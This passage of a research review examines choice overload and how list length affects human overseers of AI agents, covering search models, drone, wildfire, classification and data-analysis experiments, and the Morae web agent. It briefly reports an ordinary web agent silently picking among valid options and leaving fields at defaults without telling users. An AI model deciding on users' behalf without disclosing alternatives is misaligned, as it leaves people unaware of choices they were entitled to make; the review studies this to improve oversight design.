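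The figure of 40 per cent is probably too high, since someone who dislikes jam will dislike all 24. Dean and colleagues give a second example that does not depend on tastes being independent. Suppose 20 per cent of people choose product A when the only alternative is the default, the same is true of B and of C, and 40 per cent choose a product when any two are offered. The groups who want A, B and C cannot overlap, because any overlap would bring the total for two products below 40 per cent. All three products together should therefore attract at least 60 per cent. If only 50 per cent choose one, some people have switched to the default because the set grew, even though more people chose a product than when two were offered.

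Dean and colleagues tested their method on 1,832 people recruited online. The default option was already selected and was worth seven points, at 50 cents a point. The other twelve options were sums written out in words, such as "three plus zero plus nine minus two". Two were worth more than the default, one was worth the same and nine were worth less. Each person chose once from the full set and nine times from small sets containing the default and one or two sums.

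In each of the 23 small sets that contained a better sum than the default, people kept the default less often than they did in the full set. The extra sums in the full set had led some people to settle for less money. By the usual test there was no overload, because people kept the default in 22.3 per cent of choices from the full set and 70.7 per cent of choices from the small sets. But most of the small sets contained nothing better than the default, so people were right to keep it. A researcher who compared the full set with one small set chosen at random would have had only about a 19 per cent chance of finding a significant effect.

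More surprisingly, overload seemed to start with sets of three options, counting the default, which Dean and colleagues had expected to be too small to cause it. People kept the default more often in these sets than their choices from sets of two would predict.

Dean and colleagues' result does not show that people regretted their choices. Some may have sensibly decided that working through twelve sums was not worth a few dollars. The effect may also depend on the default being attractive. When they applied their test to another team's data on choices among lotteries, they found no overload, perhaps because the default was obviously worse than the other options.

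Their argument also weakens the 2010 average as evidence that large sets are harmless. People should usually find something they like more in a larger set, so if they end up no more satisfied, the difficulty of choosing may have cancelled out the benefit. That difficulty would be a drawback of large sets, even if people ended up no worse off than with a short list.

### When a short list does more harm

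Having too few options can also leave people worse off. In a 1978 experiment described by Misuraca and colleagues, students who could choose one of six puzzles were more motivated and performed better than students who were assigned one. More recent researchers call the harm of having too little choice "choice deprivation". According to *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025), some of this research suggests that choice deprivation reduces satisfaction more than overload does.

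Yeganloo and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,248 people in the UK. Participants first picked a cause, such as animal welfare. Then, in each of two rounds, they received 100 tokens, worth £1.25, and decided how many to give to charity. They chose from a list of either 5 or 40 charities. Some could support only one charity in each round, while others could support several.

| People who could support only one charity | 5 charities | 40 charities |
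|---|---|---|
| Average donation (tokens out of 100) | 62.9 | 66.3 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.75 |
| Regret score (1 to 5, higher means less regret) | 4.01 | 3.86 |
| Difficulty (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.94 |

When people had 40 charities to choose from, they gave slightly more and were more satisfied, but they also found the choice harder and regretted it more. Regret and satisfaction were therefore not interchangeable measures here.

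The gain in donations is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. In the second round, people who moved from 5 charities to 40 gave about nine tokens more than people who saw 5 both times, but people who saw 40 both times did not give significantly more than that same group. Some of the gain may therefore have come from seeing the list grow. Letting people support several charities had a much larger effect, raising donations by about 16 tokens.

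Participants were also better prepared than many shoppers. Yeganloo and colleagues recruited people who had given at least £50 to charity in the past year and let them pick a cause before seeing a list. That probably removed much of the uncertainty about preferences that makes overload more likely.

By contrast, a study of an Indonesian donation platform by Hilmy and colleagues, which Yeganloo and colleagues discuss, found that donors gave most when choosing among three people, less with eight and still less with ten. Each person had a photograph and a detailed story. Forty short descriptions of charities may be easier to choose from than ten detailed stories because donors can skim them.

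### What to assume about shoppers

The sensible starting assumption is that a longer list of options does not generally harm the average shopper. Someone who buys the same cereal every week can easily ignore eighty others, and a shop that removed most of them would probably annoy more customers than it helped. Harm is much more plausible when people have no favourite and must make trade-offs between many features. A deadline probably makes such a choice feel worse, but the direct evidence comes from a few small experiments.

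There is no fixed number of options at which choice becomes excessive. Zhang and Xu reanalysed data from 611 participants in an online chocolate shop and found that satisfaction seemed to peak somewhere between 24 and 50 options. Yet Dean and colleagues found signs of overload when people had only two sums and a default to choose from. Choosing from a short list can therefore still be hard if each option takes work to understand.

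## Why a longer list can lead to less checking and more use of the default

Economists can calculate how many options a sensible person would examine before stopping, given the effort it takes to learn what each one is worth. If a longer list leads even such a person to keep the default more often, choice overload can happen without anyone feeling confused or rushed.

### Why extra options should do no harm

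In the standard model of search, a person starts with a default of known value and can examine other options one at a time, with the same effort for each. The person knows the spread of quality among the options but not which ones are good, and can go back to any option already examined. The best strategy is to set a standard and stop at the first option that meets it.

Suppose each option is worth between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely, and each look costs 0.2 points. Someone who has found an option worth 8 has a one-in-five chance that the next is better, and a better one is worth 9 on average, a gain of 1 point. Another look therefore gains 0.2 points on average, exactly what it costs, so 8 is the right standard. In general, if a look costs *k* and F(x) is the chance that an option is worth less than x, the standard τ satisfies

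k = ∫ (1 − F(x)) dx,

where the integral runs from τ to the highest possible value.

This equation does not depend on the number of options. If the default is worth 6, the person keeps looking until they find an option worth at least 8 or the list runs out, and then takes the best option found. They keep the default only if nothing on the list beats it, and adding options makes that less likely. De Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, prove that this model cannot produce overload when the effort of looking is fixed and the spread of quality is known. If looking takes so much effort that the person never starts, they keep the default however long the list is.

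### Three changes that produce overload

Overload becomes possible if each option takes more effort to examine than the last, as it might for someone getting tired. Their standard for an acceptable option then falls as they go. For example, suppose someone is willing to examine one option but not two. If there is only one alternative and it is better than the default, they choose it. Adding a second alternative that is worse than the default raises their chance of keeping the default from zero to a half, because half the time they examine the worse alternative first and then give up.

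Some people decide in advance how many options to examine. A developer who decides to read two plans will read two whether the first is excellent or useless. The more poor plans the list contains, the more likely the developer is to miss a good one.

Overload can also arise when people have to learn how good the options are. A shopper who tries several bad jams may conclude that the shop is bad and leave, even though it also stocks good ones. A developer who reads three poor plans may decide that the agent has misunderstood the task and never read the fourth, which is sound. People can therefore stop searching after a run of bad options, whereas in the standard model they stop early only when they find a good one.

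In each case, people start looking but stop too soon. Two older explanations of overload predict instead that people never start, either because they find long lists unpleasant to deal with or because they take a list's length as a sign that the average option on it is poor.

### A test that recorded where people stopped

To compare these explanations, de Lara and Dean recruited 621 people online and asked each to make ten choices. The default was always worth six points. The alternatives were sums written in words, like those in Dean's earlier experiment with Ravindran and Stoye, but the researchers hid them. People pressed a button to uncover the sums one by one in a set order, with a delay of about three seconds after each, and could stop whenever they liked.

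For 307 participants, all the sums in a given choice came from either a good spread of values or a bad one, with equal chances, so they could learn from the sums they uncovered. The researchers told the other 314 that every sum came from a single spread, the average of the two, so they could not use early sums to predict later ones. The table shows how often people kept the default when the list contained something better.

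| Options, counting the default | 2 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who could learn from early sums | 9% | 38% | 41% | 44% |
| People with nothing to learn | 26% | 39% | 41% | 43% |

Among people who could learn, the rate of keeping the default was 32 percentage points higher for the longer lists than for the shortest. Half of that increase came from people who began to look but stopped before reaching a better sum, and only 4 points came from people who never looked. The remaining 12 points came from people who uncovered a better sum but still kept the default, either because they got the arithmetic wrong or because they clicked without working it out. An overseer can also open a plan without reading it, so a log of opened plans would overstate how much checking was done.

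People kept the default more often when the first sum better than it came later in the list, which the search explanations predict and the older ones do not. They were also more likely to stop once they had seen a sum better than the default, which counts against the idea that they had decided in advance how many to check.

The evidence for the other two changes is less clear. The share of people who had stopped checking was higher further down the list, as expected if checking becomes more burdensome, but that share can only grow anyway. Poor early sums made people more likely to keep the default, though mainly when at least the first eight sums were all worse than the default. On the longer lists, people with nothing to learn kept the default about as often as everyone else. Overload was smaller in their group only because they kept the default more often on the shortest lists, and the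 figures for those lists are based on only about 50 choices per group.

A default does not always make people search worse. In experiments, Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (*Choosing to search*, 2025) found that a default can raise the standard people hold other options to, and that people who reject the default are likely to find something better.

Outside the laboratory, people may be much more likely to never start looking through the options. *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 1.6 million customers of an online retailer. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, each customer saw a message recommending between one and four products, starting with the item that had originally interested them. The chance of a purchase rose and then fell as the number of products grew. Up to 64 per cent of the fall came from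 customers becoming less likely to click on any product.

The laboratory participants had agreed to spend their time choosing, while the shoppers could ignore the message. Like the shoppers, a developer interrupted by a menu has other things to do, but the developer usually wants the agent to finish the task. The retailer's messages were about as short as the menus in Claude Code, so the length of even a short list can affect whether people look.

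### Searching to avoid regret

People may also be reluctant to start because they fear looking in the wrong places. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (Auster and Che, 2025) models a person facing several closed boxes, each either empty or containing a prize. Opening a box has a fixed cost, and the person can walk away with nothing at any time. The person has no idea how likely the prizes are, unlike the searcher in standard models.

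The person therefore picks the strategy whose worst-case regret is smallest. Regret here is the difference between what the person ends up with and what they could have had if they had known what was in every box. People anticipate this regret before they choose, unlike the regret that Inbar and colleagues measured afterwards.

Suppose a box may contain a prize worth 10, and opening it costs 1. Never opening it risks missing a net gain of 9, while always opening it risks wasting 1. Opening it with a probability of 90 per cent minimises the worst-case expected regret, because the expected regret is then 0.9 whether the box is full or empty.

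With more boxes, the worst case is a single prize that could be in any of them, or in none. If there are 12 boxes, a person who knew where the prize was would open one, but a person who opens them in random order needs 6.5 on average. If there is no prize, the search wastes the cost of opening all 12. To limit the possible regret, the person becomes less likely to start as the number of boxes grows. For a prize worth *u*, a cost of *c* per box and *n* boxes, the probability of starting is

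(u − c) / (u + (n − 1)c/2),

as long as the prize is worth more than the average cost of finding it. With a prize of 10 and a cost of 1, the probability is 82 per cent for 3 boxes, 58 per cent for 12 and 49 per cent for 18. With 19 or more the person never starts, because finding the prize would cost at least 10 on average.

The decline is slower if each box has the same unknown chance of containing a prize, independently of the others. The probability of starting is then 89 per cent for 3 boxes and 83 per cent for 12, though it still approaches zero as the list grows. The average number of boxes opened can rise at first, because those who start have more to open.

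Auster and Che attribute the reluctance to people not knowing where to begin. They repeat the analysis with a milder kind of regret, in which people compare themselves with someone who knows how common prizes are but not which boxes hold them. People then don't regret opening the wrong box first, and they open more boxes as the list grows.

A recommendation could therefore get people searching again by giving them a place to start. Auster and Che present this as an implication for design, but they show mathematically only that an easy first step can help. In their example of two boxes with equal prizes, making one easier to open and the other harder by the same amount raises the chance that the person opens any box.

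Few people are likely to plan for the worst case this strictly, and Auster and Che do not test whether anyone does. The experiment with hidden sums cannot show this either, because the participants knew how the researchers had generated the values. The retailer's results fit the model, but a simple dislike of long messages would also explain them.

A more serious limitation for oversight is that the model requires a person to open a box before taking what is inside, whereas an overseer can approve a recommended plan without reading it. So although a recommendation encourages search in the model, in practice it could lead overseers to stop searching.

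### An illustration with two minutes to read

In both models, one look reveals everything about an option. But an overseer short of time may look at every plan and miss what is wrong with it. The following example uses invented numbers.

An overseer has 120 seconds to review a list of plans, each with a 5 per cent chance of containing a flaw. If a plan is flawed, reading it for *t* seconds reveals the flaw with probability

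1 − exp(−t/30).

Under this formula, finding a flaw takes 30 seconds on average, and each extra second of reading adds less to the chance of finding it than the one before. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same curve to model people checking AI-written drafts, and traces it to Koopman's work on search theory in the 1940s.

The overseer divides the time equally among the plans and approves each one in which they find no flaw. All the approved plans in a batch go ahead, whereas with a menu the overseer picks one approved plan at random.

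| | 3 plans | 12 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per plan | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Chance of finding the flaw in a flawed plan | 74% | 28% |
| Expected missed flaws if all approved plans go ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Chance of a missed flaw if only one goes ahead | 1.4% | 3.6% |

When every approved plan goes ahead, the expected number of missed flaws rises about elevenfold, because there are four times as many plans and each flaw is 2.7 times as likely to be missed. To bring that number back to 0.04 with 12 plans, the overseer would need about 82 seconds per plan, or 16 minutes in total, which is about eight times the original reading time.

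Patent offices provide some evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time per item. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which makes a similar argument about fixed reviewing capacity, cites research on promotions that reduce the hours patent examiners have for each application. After these promotions, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

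A longer menu adds much less risk than a longer batch. The overseer can reduce the risk further by spending 60 seconds skimming the whole menu and 60 seconds checking the chosen plan. The final check alone finds about 86 per cent of flaws in that plan, however long the menu is. The chance that a flawed plan goes ahead falls to about 0.7 per cent, lower even than with three plans and no final check. With 12 plans, though, the overseer has only five seconds to skim each one, and so may pick a poorer plan or one that merely looks good.

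### The assumptions that matter most

The benefit of the final check depends heavily on how quickly the overseer can find a flaw. An average of 30 seconds may be reasonable for a short script, but it is optimistic for a plan that represents several hundred commands. If the average were five minutes, the final 60-second check would find only 18 per cent of flaws. The overseer would find 12 per cent when reading 3 plans for 40 seconds each, and 3 per cent when reading 12 for 10 seconds each. A short menu would still be safer than a long batch, but two minutes would not be enough to review either properly.

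Some flaws may also be impossible to find by reading, such as a command that fails only on one server. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a similar curve for human review of AI output, but allow for a share of errors that review cannot catch. If a fifth of flaws were of this kind, the 60-second check would find 69 per cent of all flaws instead of 86 per cent.

Equal reading times are also a doubtful assumption, because people facing many alternatives quickly narrow them down to between two and five, according to *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models*. With a menu, an overseer who read only 3 of the 12 plans, for 40 seconds each, and picked one of them would have a 1.4 per cent chance of missing a flaw, instead of 3.6 per cent with equal reading times. With a batch, reading three plans and approving the other nine unread would raise expected missed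 flaws from 0.43 to 0.49.

Unequal reading can greatly reduce the number of missed flaws, but only if some plans are riskier than others and the overseer correctly identifies them. Suppose two of the 12 plans each have a 25 per cent chance of a flaw and the other ten each have a 1 per cent chance, so the expected number of flaws is still 0.6. An overseer who spends a minute on each risky plan and approves the rest unread misses about 0.17 flaws on average, compared with 0.43 for equal reading.

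If each plan still has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw and the overseer judges each separately, the expected number of missed flaws is the same whether or not flaws are independent. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may put the same flaw in every plan. Finding it in one plan of a batch could then alert the overseer to the rest, which would make the batch much safer. If the plans were alternatives on a menu, none would be sound, so a longer list would offer no protection.

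The example also leaves out tiredness, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models as a finite budget of attention. Tiredness probably matters less than reading speed over a single two-minute review.

Finally, the overseer might not use the whole two minutes. In Lijo's model, people check only if it saves time overall. If a plan has a 5 per cent chance of a flaw and finding it takes an average of 30 seconds, checking saves time only if a missed flaw would waste at least ten minutes more than one found in time. An overseer who wrongly believes that the chance is 0.5 per cent would not check unless the difference was at least 100 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo find that a backlog of other work has a similar effect, because every minute of review delays everything else.

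Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer that checks another AI's briefs, each containing nine figures. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he gave it a rate ten times lower, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. People may respond differently, but an overseer who trusts an agent too much could also check too little, whatever the length of the list.

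## Experiments that vary how many options an overseer sees

If time is fixed, a longer list leaves less time for each option, but people might still decide just as well. To test this, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, gave people overseeing a simulated delivery drone the same emergency but different numbers of ways to deal with it.

### Seven seconds to save a drone

The 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying by itself, with readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. Towards the end of each video, a sound warned them of a problem, such as a low battery or trees ahead, and the display highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later the video disappeared and six actions came up: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose. They then explained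 their decision in writing and learned whether the drone had survived.

One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it did not recommend, which left four, two or one. In the first nine rounds only one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out.

People who could select only one action made more correct decisions than any other group, and made them faster. That action was always the right one, so they could fail only by doing nothing. Their success shows the value of a perfect AI, but it is little evidence of how people cope with choice.

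The groups with two, four and six actions make a better comparison, because people in all three could choose wrongly. Faas and colleagues found no significant pairwise differences in accuracy between these groups, though accuracy tended to fall as the number of actions grew. They also used regressions to track accuracy over the course of the experiment. Adding up the coefficients gives these approximate rates of correct decisions.

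| Selectable actions | Expected from guessing | First round | Fifth round | Ninth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 48% | 70% | 62% |
| Four | 25% | 46% | 57% | 60% |
| Six | 17% | 33% | 50% | 61% |

In the first round, people who saw six actions were right about 15 percentage points less often than people who saw two, a statistically significant difference. By the ninth round the gap had nearly closed. Practice is the most likely reason, because participants got feedback after every decision. Someone who approves similar shell commands all day may also get some of this practice. But a developer choosing how to move a database may see a new set of plans each time, and rarely learns how the rejected ones would have turned out. The first-round results may therefore be the better guide to how people choose among plans.

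The early result looks like choice overload, but guessing alone would produce a bigger drop. Suppose a person knows the right action with probability *p* and otherwise picks at random from *k* actions. The chance of a correct decision is then

p + (1 − p)/k.

With two actions, 48 per cent correct in the first round is no better than guessing, so *p* is about zero. With four actions *p* is 28 per cent, and with six it is 20 per cent. In the ninth round, *p* is 24 per cent with two actions, 47 per cent with four and 53 per cent with six. On this calculation, people with more actions to choose from knew more about what to do, which is the opposite of what choice overload predicts.

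For the groups with two and four actions, Faas and colleagues kept the wrong actions that people had picked most often in an earlier study. The two-action group therefore faced the hardest comparison in every round, and the six-action group faced the same comparison plus some actions that were easier to dismiss. For example, someone who can't decide between flying higher and flying left gets no help when the AI greys out "land immediately", which they were never going to choose. Going from two actions to six probably added less difficulty than you would expect from the number of actions alone.

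Failing to choose within seven seconds also counted as an error. If one participant in ten ran out of time in the first round, 48 per cent correct overall would mean 53 per cent correct among those who answered. More options might have made people run out of time, choose badly or both, and the accuracy figures don't show which. Faas and colleagues asked everyone who chose nothing to give a reason, and they published their data, so someone could still count the missing answers.

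### Effort and the feeling of control

The regressions also give approximate figures for participants' ratings of their workload and their autonomy, meaning how far they felt able to make their own decisions. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Ninth round | One action | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time (seconds) | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Workload | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Felt autonomy | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

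People with six actions took no longer than people with two, so they spent about a third as much time per action. On average they used only about half of the seven-second limit, so it may have made them hurry but did not usually cut them off.

The workload score combined two questions, one about mental demand and one about how rushed the pace felt. In pairwise tests, workload was lower with one action than with four or six, but in the regression the first-round differences were only about 0.3 points and could be due to chance. A separate score for feeling rushed would have been more useful, since Inbar and colleagues found that feeling rushed was associated with regret.

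People felt clearly less autonomous with one action than with any other number, and the gap grew over the ten rounds. People with one action also found the task less meaningful than people with two or six did. Adding actions beyond two made no significant difference to either feeling. Faas and colleagues suggest that an AI could therefore remove bad options without making overseers feel powerless. They also warn that a designer could keep overseers content with choices that barely affect what the system does.

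Among participants who had at least two actions to choose from, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy. Faas and colleagues take this as support for the idea that autonomy helps people perform. However, participants rated their autonomy after learning what had happened to the drone, and those who had saved it may have felt more in control because they succeeded.

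In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. People with one selectable action took about 3.1 seconds, hardly longer than in the ninth round, so there is little sign that a bad recommendation made them hesitate. They had no good reason to hesitate, since refusing would also have crashed the drone. By contrast, an overseer who is offered a dangerous database plan can usually refuse it and keep the old database.

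The experiment may also understate overload. Participants watched the emergency for ten seconds before the actions appeared, and most of the actions were the same every time, so many people could have decided to fly higher and then looked for that button. Shoppers who already know what they want seem to do well with a large choice. By contrast, a developer can't settle on one of an agent's plans before reading what the agent proposes.

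However, participants had to justify every decision. Scheibehenne and colleagues suspected that having to give reasons caused overload among charity donors, so this requirement might have made the longer lists harder. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because every group had to give reasons.

### When an imperfect AI narrows the choice

By the ninth round, people offered six actions chose correctly about 61 per cent of the time. Offering one recommended action would have done better only if the AI was right more often than that and people followed its recommendation. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) looked for the best amount of choice to leave people when the AI can make mistakes.

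Straitouri and colleagues asked 1,600 people to play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, while the others may spread the fire to their neighbours. An AI scores each burning tile from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to put it out, and the player can pick only from tiles that score close enough to the best one. The researchers varied how close a tile's score had to be, which changed how many tiles the player could choose from.

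Suppose four burning tiles score 1, 0.93, 0.6 and 0. With an allowance of 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. With an allowance of 0.5 they can choose among three, and with an allowance of 1 they can choose any tile. With an allowance of 0, the AI in effect plays by itself. (The actual rule also gave every tile except the best a small random boost.)

People did best with an allowance of about 0.1. On a measure based on how many tiles caught fire, they scored 29.65 per cent better than people with a free choice and 2.31 per cent better than the AI playing alone. By the same measure, the AI alone would have beaten people with a free choice by about 28 per cent, so most of the improvement could have come from the AI alone, and the players' own judgement added only a little.

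Even that remainder may be slightly too high, because Straitouri and colleagues tried about 40 allowances and the best one probably did well partly by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since several of the allowances beat the AI.

The allowance can't be converted into a recommended menu length, because the same allowance can leave one tile when the AI has a clear favourite and several when it rates them about equally. This uses people's attention sensibly, since they get a say where the AI sees little difference between the options. But they get no say when the AI is confidently wrong. A player who could see that the AI had missed the most dangerous tile had no way to pick it.

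The paper also uses the word "regret", but to mean how far an allowance falls short of the best possible one. Nobody asked the players whether they regretted their moves.

### Shortlists that people may ignore

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested giving people a shortlist of likely answers while still letting them choose any answer. They report that Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez had earlier compared people who had to choose from such a list with people who did not have to.

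The shortlists came from a method called conformal prediction. An AI model scores how likely each possible answer is. The researchers then test the model on examples with known answers to find how far down its ranking a list has to go to contain the right answer in, say, 92 per cent of cases. The list may have a single answer when the model is confident, and it grows when the model is unsure.

In one of the three tasks, participants read a Reddit comment and picked the best-fitting emotion from a list of ten. The screen might suggest admiration, approval or optimism, with a 92 per cent chance that one of these was the answer. In another task, participants identified an object in a photograph that flashed for 0.22 seconds, and in the third they classified names, for instance as an athlete or a company. For each task, 50 people got no suggestions, 50 always got the model's three likeliest answers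 and 50 got a list of varying length.

| Task | Possible answers | Average length of the varying list | Model's first choice correct | Advantage over fixed lists of three (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 20 | 1.68 | 83.3% | 0.5 |
| Emotions in comments | 10 | 2.49 | 67.2% | 0.4 |
| Types of name | 20 | 1.82 | 91.1% | 0.7 |

People with the varying lists were more accurate than both people with no suggestions and people who always saw three. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, so the varying lists helped either because they were shorter on average or because people could infer the model's confidence from their length, but the design cannot show which.

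Response times showed no consistent pattern. The varying lists clearly saved time only when people were classifying names, and for emotions the people with no suggestions were fastest on average. Reading a shortlist takes time, and a shortlist may help little when there are only ten possible answers. Participants had no time limit, but most of their pay was fixed, which gave them a reason to be quick.

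Cresswell and colleagues then gave another 50 people longer lists for the emotion task, with an average of 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent with the longer lists, 59.1 per cent with the shorter lists and 55.4 per cent with fixed lists of three. The difference of about two points between the longer and shorter lists could easily be chance in groups of this size, so it is weak evidence that extra options do harm.

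People were also less accurate on items with longer lists, but mainly because the model offers more answers when an item is hard. People who saw no suggestions also did worse on those items, so list length cannot be the main cause. Records from a coding agent that shows more plans when a task is ambiguous would have the same problem. Its overseers might make more mistakes with longer menus even if menu length had no effect on them.

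When Cresswell and colleagues compared lists of equal length, the group given generally shorter lists and the group given longer ones were about equally accurate. The longer-list group had done worse overall because it saw fewer lists with only one answer. As with the drone, much of the benefit of short lists came from cases in which the AI gave only one answer, which was usually right.

In two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was also more accurate than the answers people gave with its help. In the emotion task, its first choice was right 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 59.1 per cent for people given the lists of varying length. People did better than the model only in the photograph task, where some people recognised kinds of object that the model often got wrong.

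People with varying lists chose an answer from the list 92 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the task, which was close to the stated chance that the list contained the right answer. This suggests that they trusted the lists to a reasonable degree overall. But an overseer needs to reject a list when the right answer is missing, and someone could match the overall rate while rejecting good lists and accepting bad ones.

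### Several analyses instead of one

These experiments mostly test how far to shorten a list of options. Coding agents, by contrast, often show only one result, even when other reasonable choices would have produced a different one. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of also showing people the alternatives.

The researchers worked with data analysis, where the answer can change depending on which statistical model is used or which other factors are taken into account. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each, they had nine analyses based on choices that experts considered defensible, with results ranging from a negative effect to a positive one.

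The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each answered one question after seeing a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other question, half saw three analyses (those with the lowest, middle and highest results) and half saw all nine. Participants stated their beliefs both before and after seeing the results.

The researchers measured how much people relied on an extreme result with a score called the weight of advice:

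(final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief).

A score of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who starts with an estimate of 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 scores 0.6.

| Outcome | Several analyses compared with one | Nine compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
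| Review time (seconds) | +138 (103 to 173) | +26 (−64 to 115) |
| Mental load from the complexity of the task (scale 1 to 9) | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Mental load from the presentation (scale 1 to 9) | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |

The ranges in brackets show how uncertain each estimate is. Seeing several analyses clearly reduced people's reliance on an extreme result, with a standardised effect of −0.63, which is large for a psychology experiment. People's final beliefs also tended to be closer to the middle of the nine results. However, they spent more than two extra minutes reading and had a higher mental load.

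The effect is less surprising than its size suggests. People who saw a single analysis always saw an extreme one, with no indication that it was unusual, while those who saw several could also see the middle result and the opposite extreme. Even a careful reader with one analysis would have moved towards an extreme, so this is mainly evidence that people use extra information when they have it. The researchers also excluded people with very high or very low weight-of-advice scores, which they had not planned to do when they registered the study.

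Without help, few people came up with alternatives. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific factor or statistical model, and about ten more said only that they would change one. One of them wanted to try other approaches but could not think of any. Overseers who see one plan for moving a database may similarly not think to ask whether it could be moved one table at a time, and a menu helps by showing them that option.

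The comparison between three analyses and nine comes closer to testing overload, but its results are largely inconclusive because all the estimates are small and their uncertainty ranges include zero. Nine analyses might have reduced people's reliance on extreme results slightly more than three did, or might have made no difference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a slight drop in the mental effort that helps people learn, and they suggest that a sample of three may be a good compromise. This suggestion is reasonable, but the study was too small to confirm it, with about 24 people in each group.

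Given multiple results, some people became less certain, some settled on the middle one, and some looked for the one correct analysis. One participant chose the analysis closest to what they already believed. Making the same choice could be dangerous for an overseer, because a longer list of plans is more likely to contain one that suits their preconceptions.

The researchers encouraged participants to move on after ten minutes but did not stop them. People who saw several analyses took 138 seconds longer, which is more than the two minutes that the overseer in the earlier example had for the whole review. With a fixed time limit, people would have had to skim, and the benefit might have shrunk.

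The participants were also reviewing analyses that the agent had supposedly finished, and none of these could delete anything. They reported a belief instead of choosing a plan. A person can average nine estimates and get a sensible answer, but can't combine three plans for moving a database that way.

### An agent that stops to ask

An agent can also offer alternatives while it is working. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built Morae, a web agent for blind and low-vision people, who often cannot see which options an agent is passing over. If a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water and several flavours tie for the lowest price, Morae pauses, describes the differences and lets the user choose.

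Before building their system, Peng and colleagues had four blind or low-vision people use an ordinary web agent for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks. In 75 of them it had picked one of several valid options without asking, and in another 107 it had left fields empty or kept default values that the user had not specified. The researchers later reviewed some of the tasks with the participants, who had not realised in 95 per cent of the ambiguous cases that other valid options existed.

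Ten other people then tried nine tasks on shopping, calendar and document websites using Morae, OpenAI's Operator and TaxyAI, the program on which Peng and colleagues had based Morae.

| Average per person | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a task (seconds) | 129 | 87 | 56 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

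Users took longer with Morae than with the other two agents, which more often chose for them. But with Morae they completed more tasks, made more choices that suited them, and were more satisfied with their choices, giving it an average of 6.8 out of 7. Making more of the choices themselves seems to have been worth the extra time, which fits the research on choice deprivation.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the menus. Morae also played distinct sounds when it clicked, typed, needed an answer or completed an action, while Operator showed its work as remote images that screen readers could not read. Some users may have completed more tasks with Morae because they could tell what was happening. Peng and colleagues also did not vary the number of options, so it is unknown whether satisfaction would have fallen with a menu of ten.

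Morae also often paused at the wrong time. In a separate test on 256 tasks, about 40 per cent of its pauses were unnecessary or came too early, and it missed about 30 per cent of the points where it should have paused. It succeeded more often than Operator on tasks that needed the user's input (66 against 51 per cent), but less often on tasks that did not (45 against 56 per cent).

### How much of the hypothesis these experiments test

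Only the drone experiment combined a tight deadline with different numbers of options.

| Experiment | Task | Options | Time limit | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | Save a drone | 1, 2, 4 or 6 actions | 7 seconds | Accuracy, time, workload, felt autonomy | One action, always correct, was best. Six was worse than two at first, but not by the ninth round |
| Straitouri and colleagues | Contain a wildfire | From the AI's favourite tile to all burning tiles | No deadline reported | Tiles saved | A narrowed choice beat a free one by about 30% and the AI by about 2% |
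| Cresswell and colleagues | Classify pictures, comments and names | No list, 3 suggestions, or a varying number | None for answers | Accuracy, time | Varying lists gave the best accuracy, with no consistent effect on time |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Judge an agent's data analysis | 1, 3 or 9 analyses | Encouraged to move on after 10 minutes | Reliance on extremes, time, mental load | Several beat one but took 138 seconds longer. Nine differed little from three |
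| Peng and colleagues | Use websites | A menu when the agent paused, compared with agents that more often chose for the user | None per task reported | Preferred choices, tasks completed, satisfaction | Users did better with the menus but took longer |

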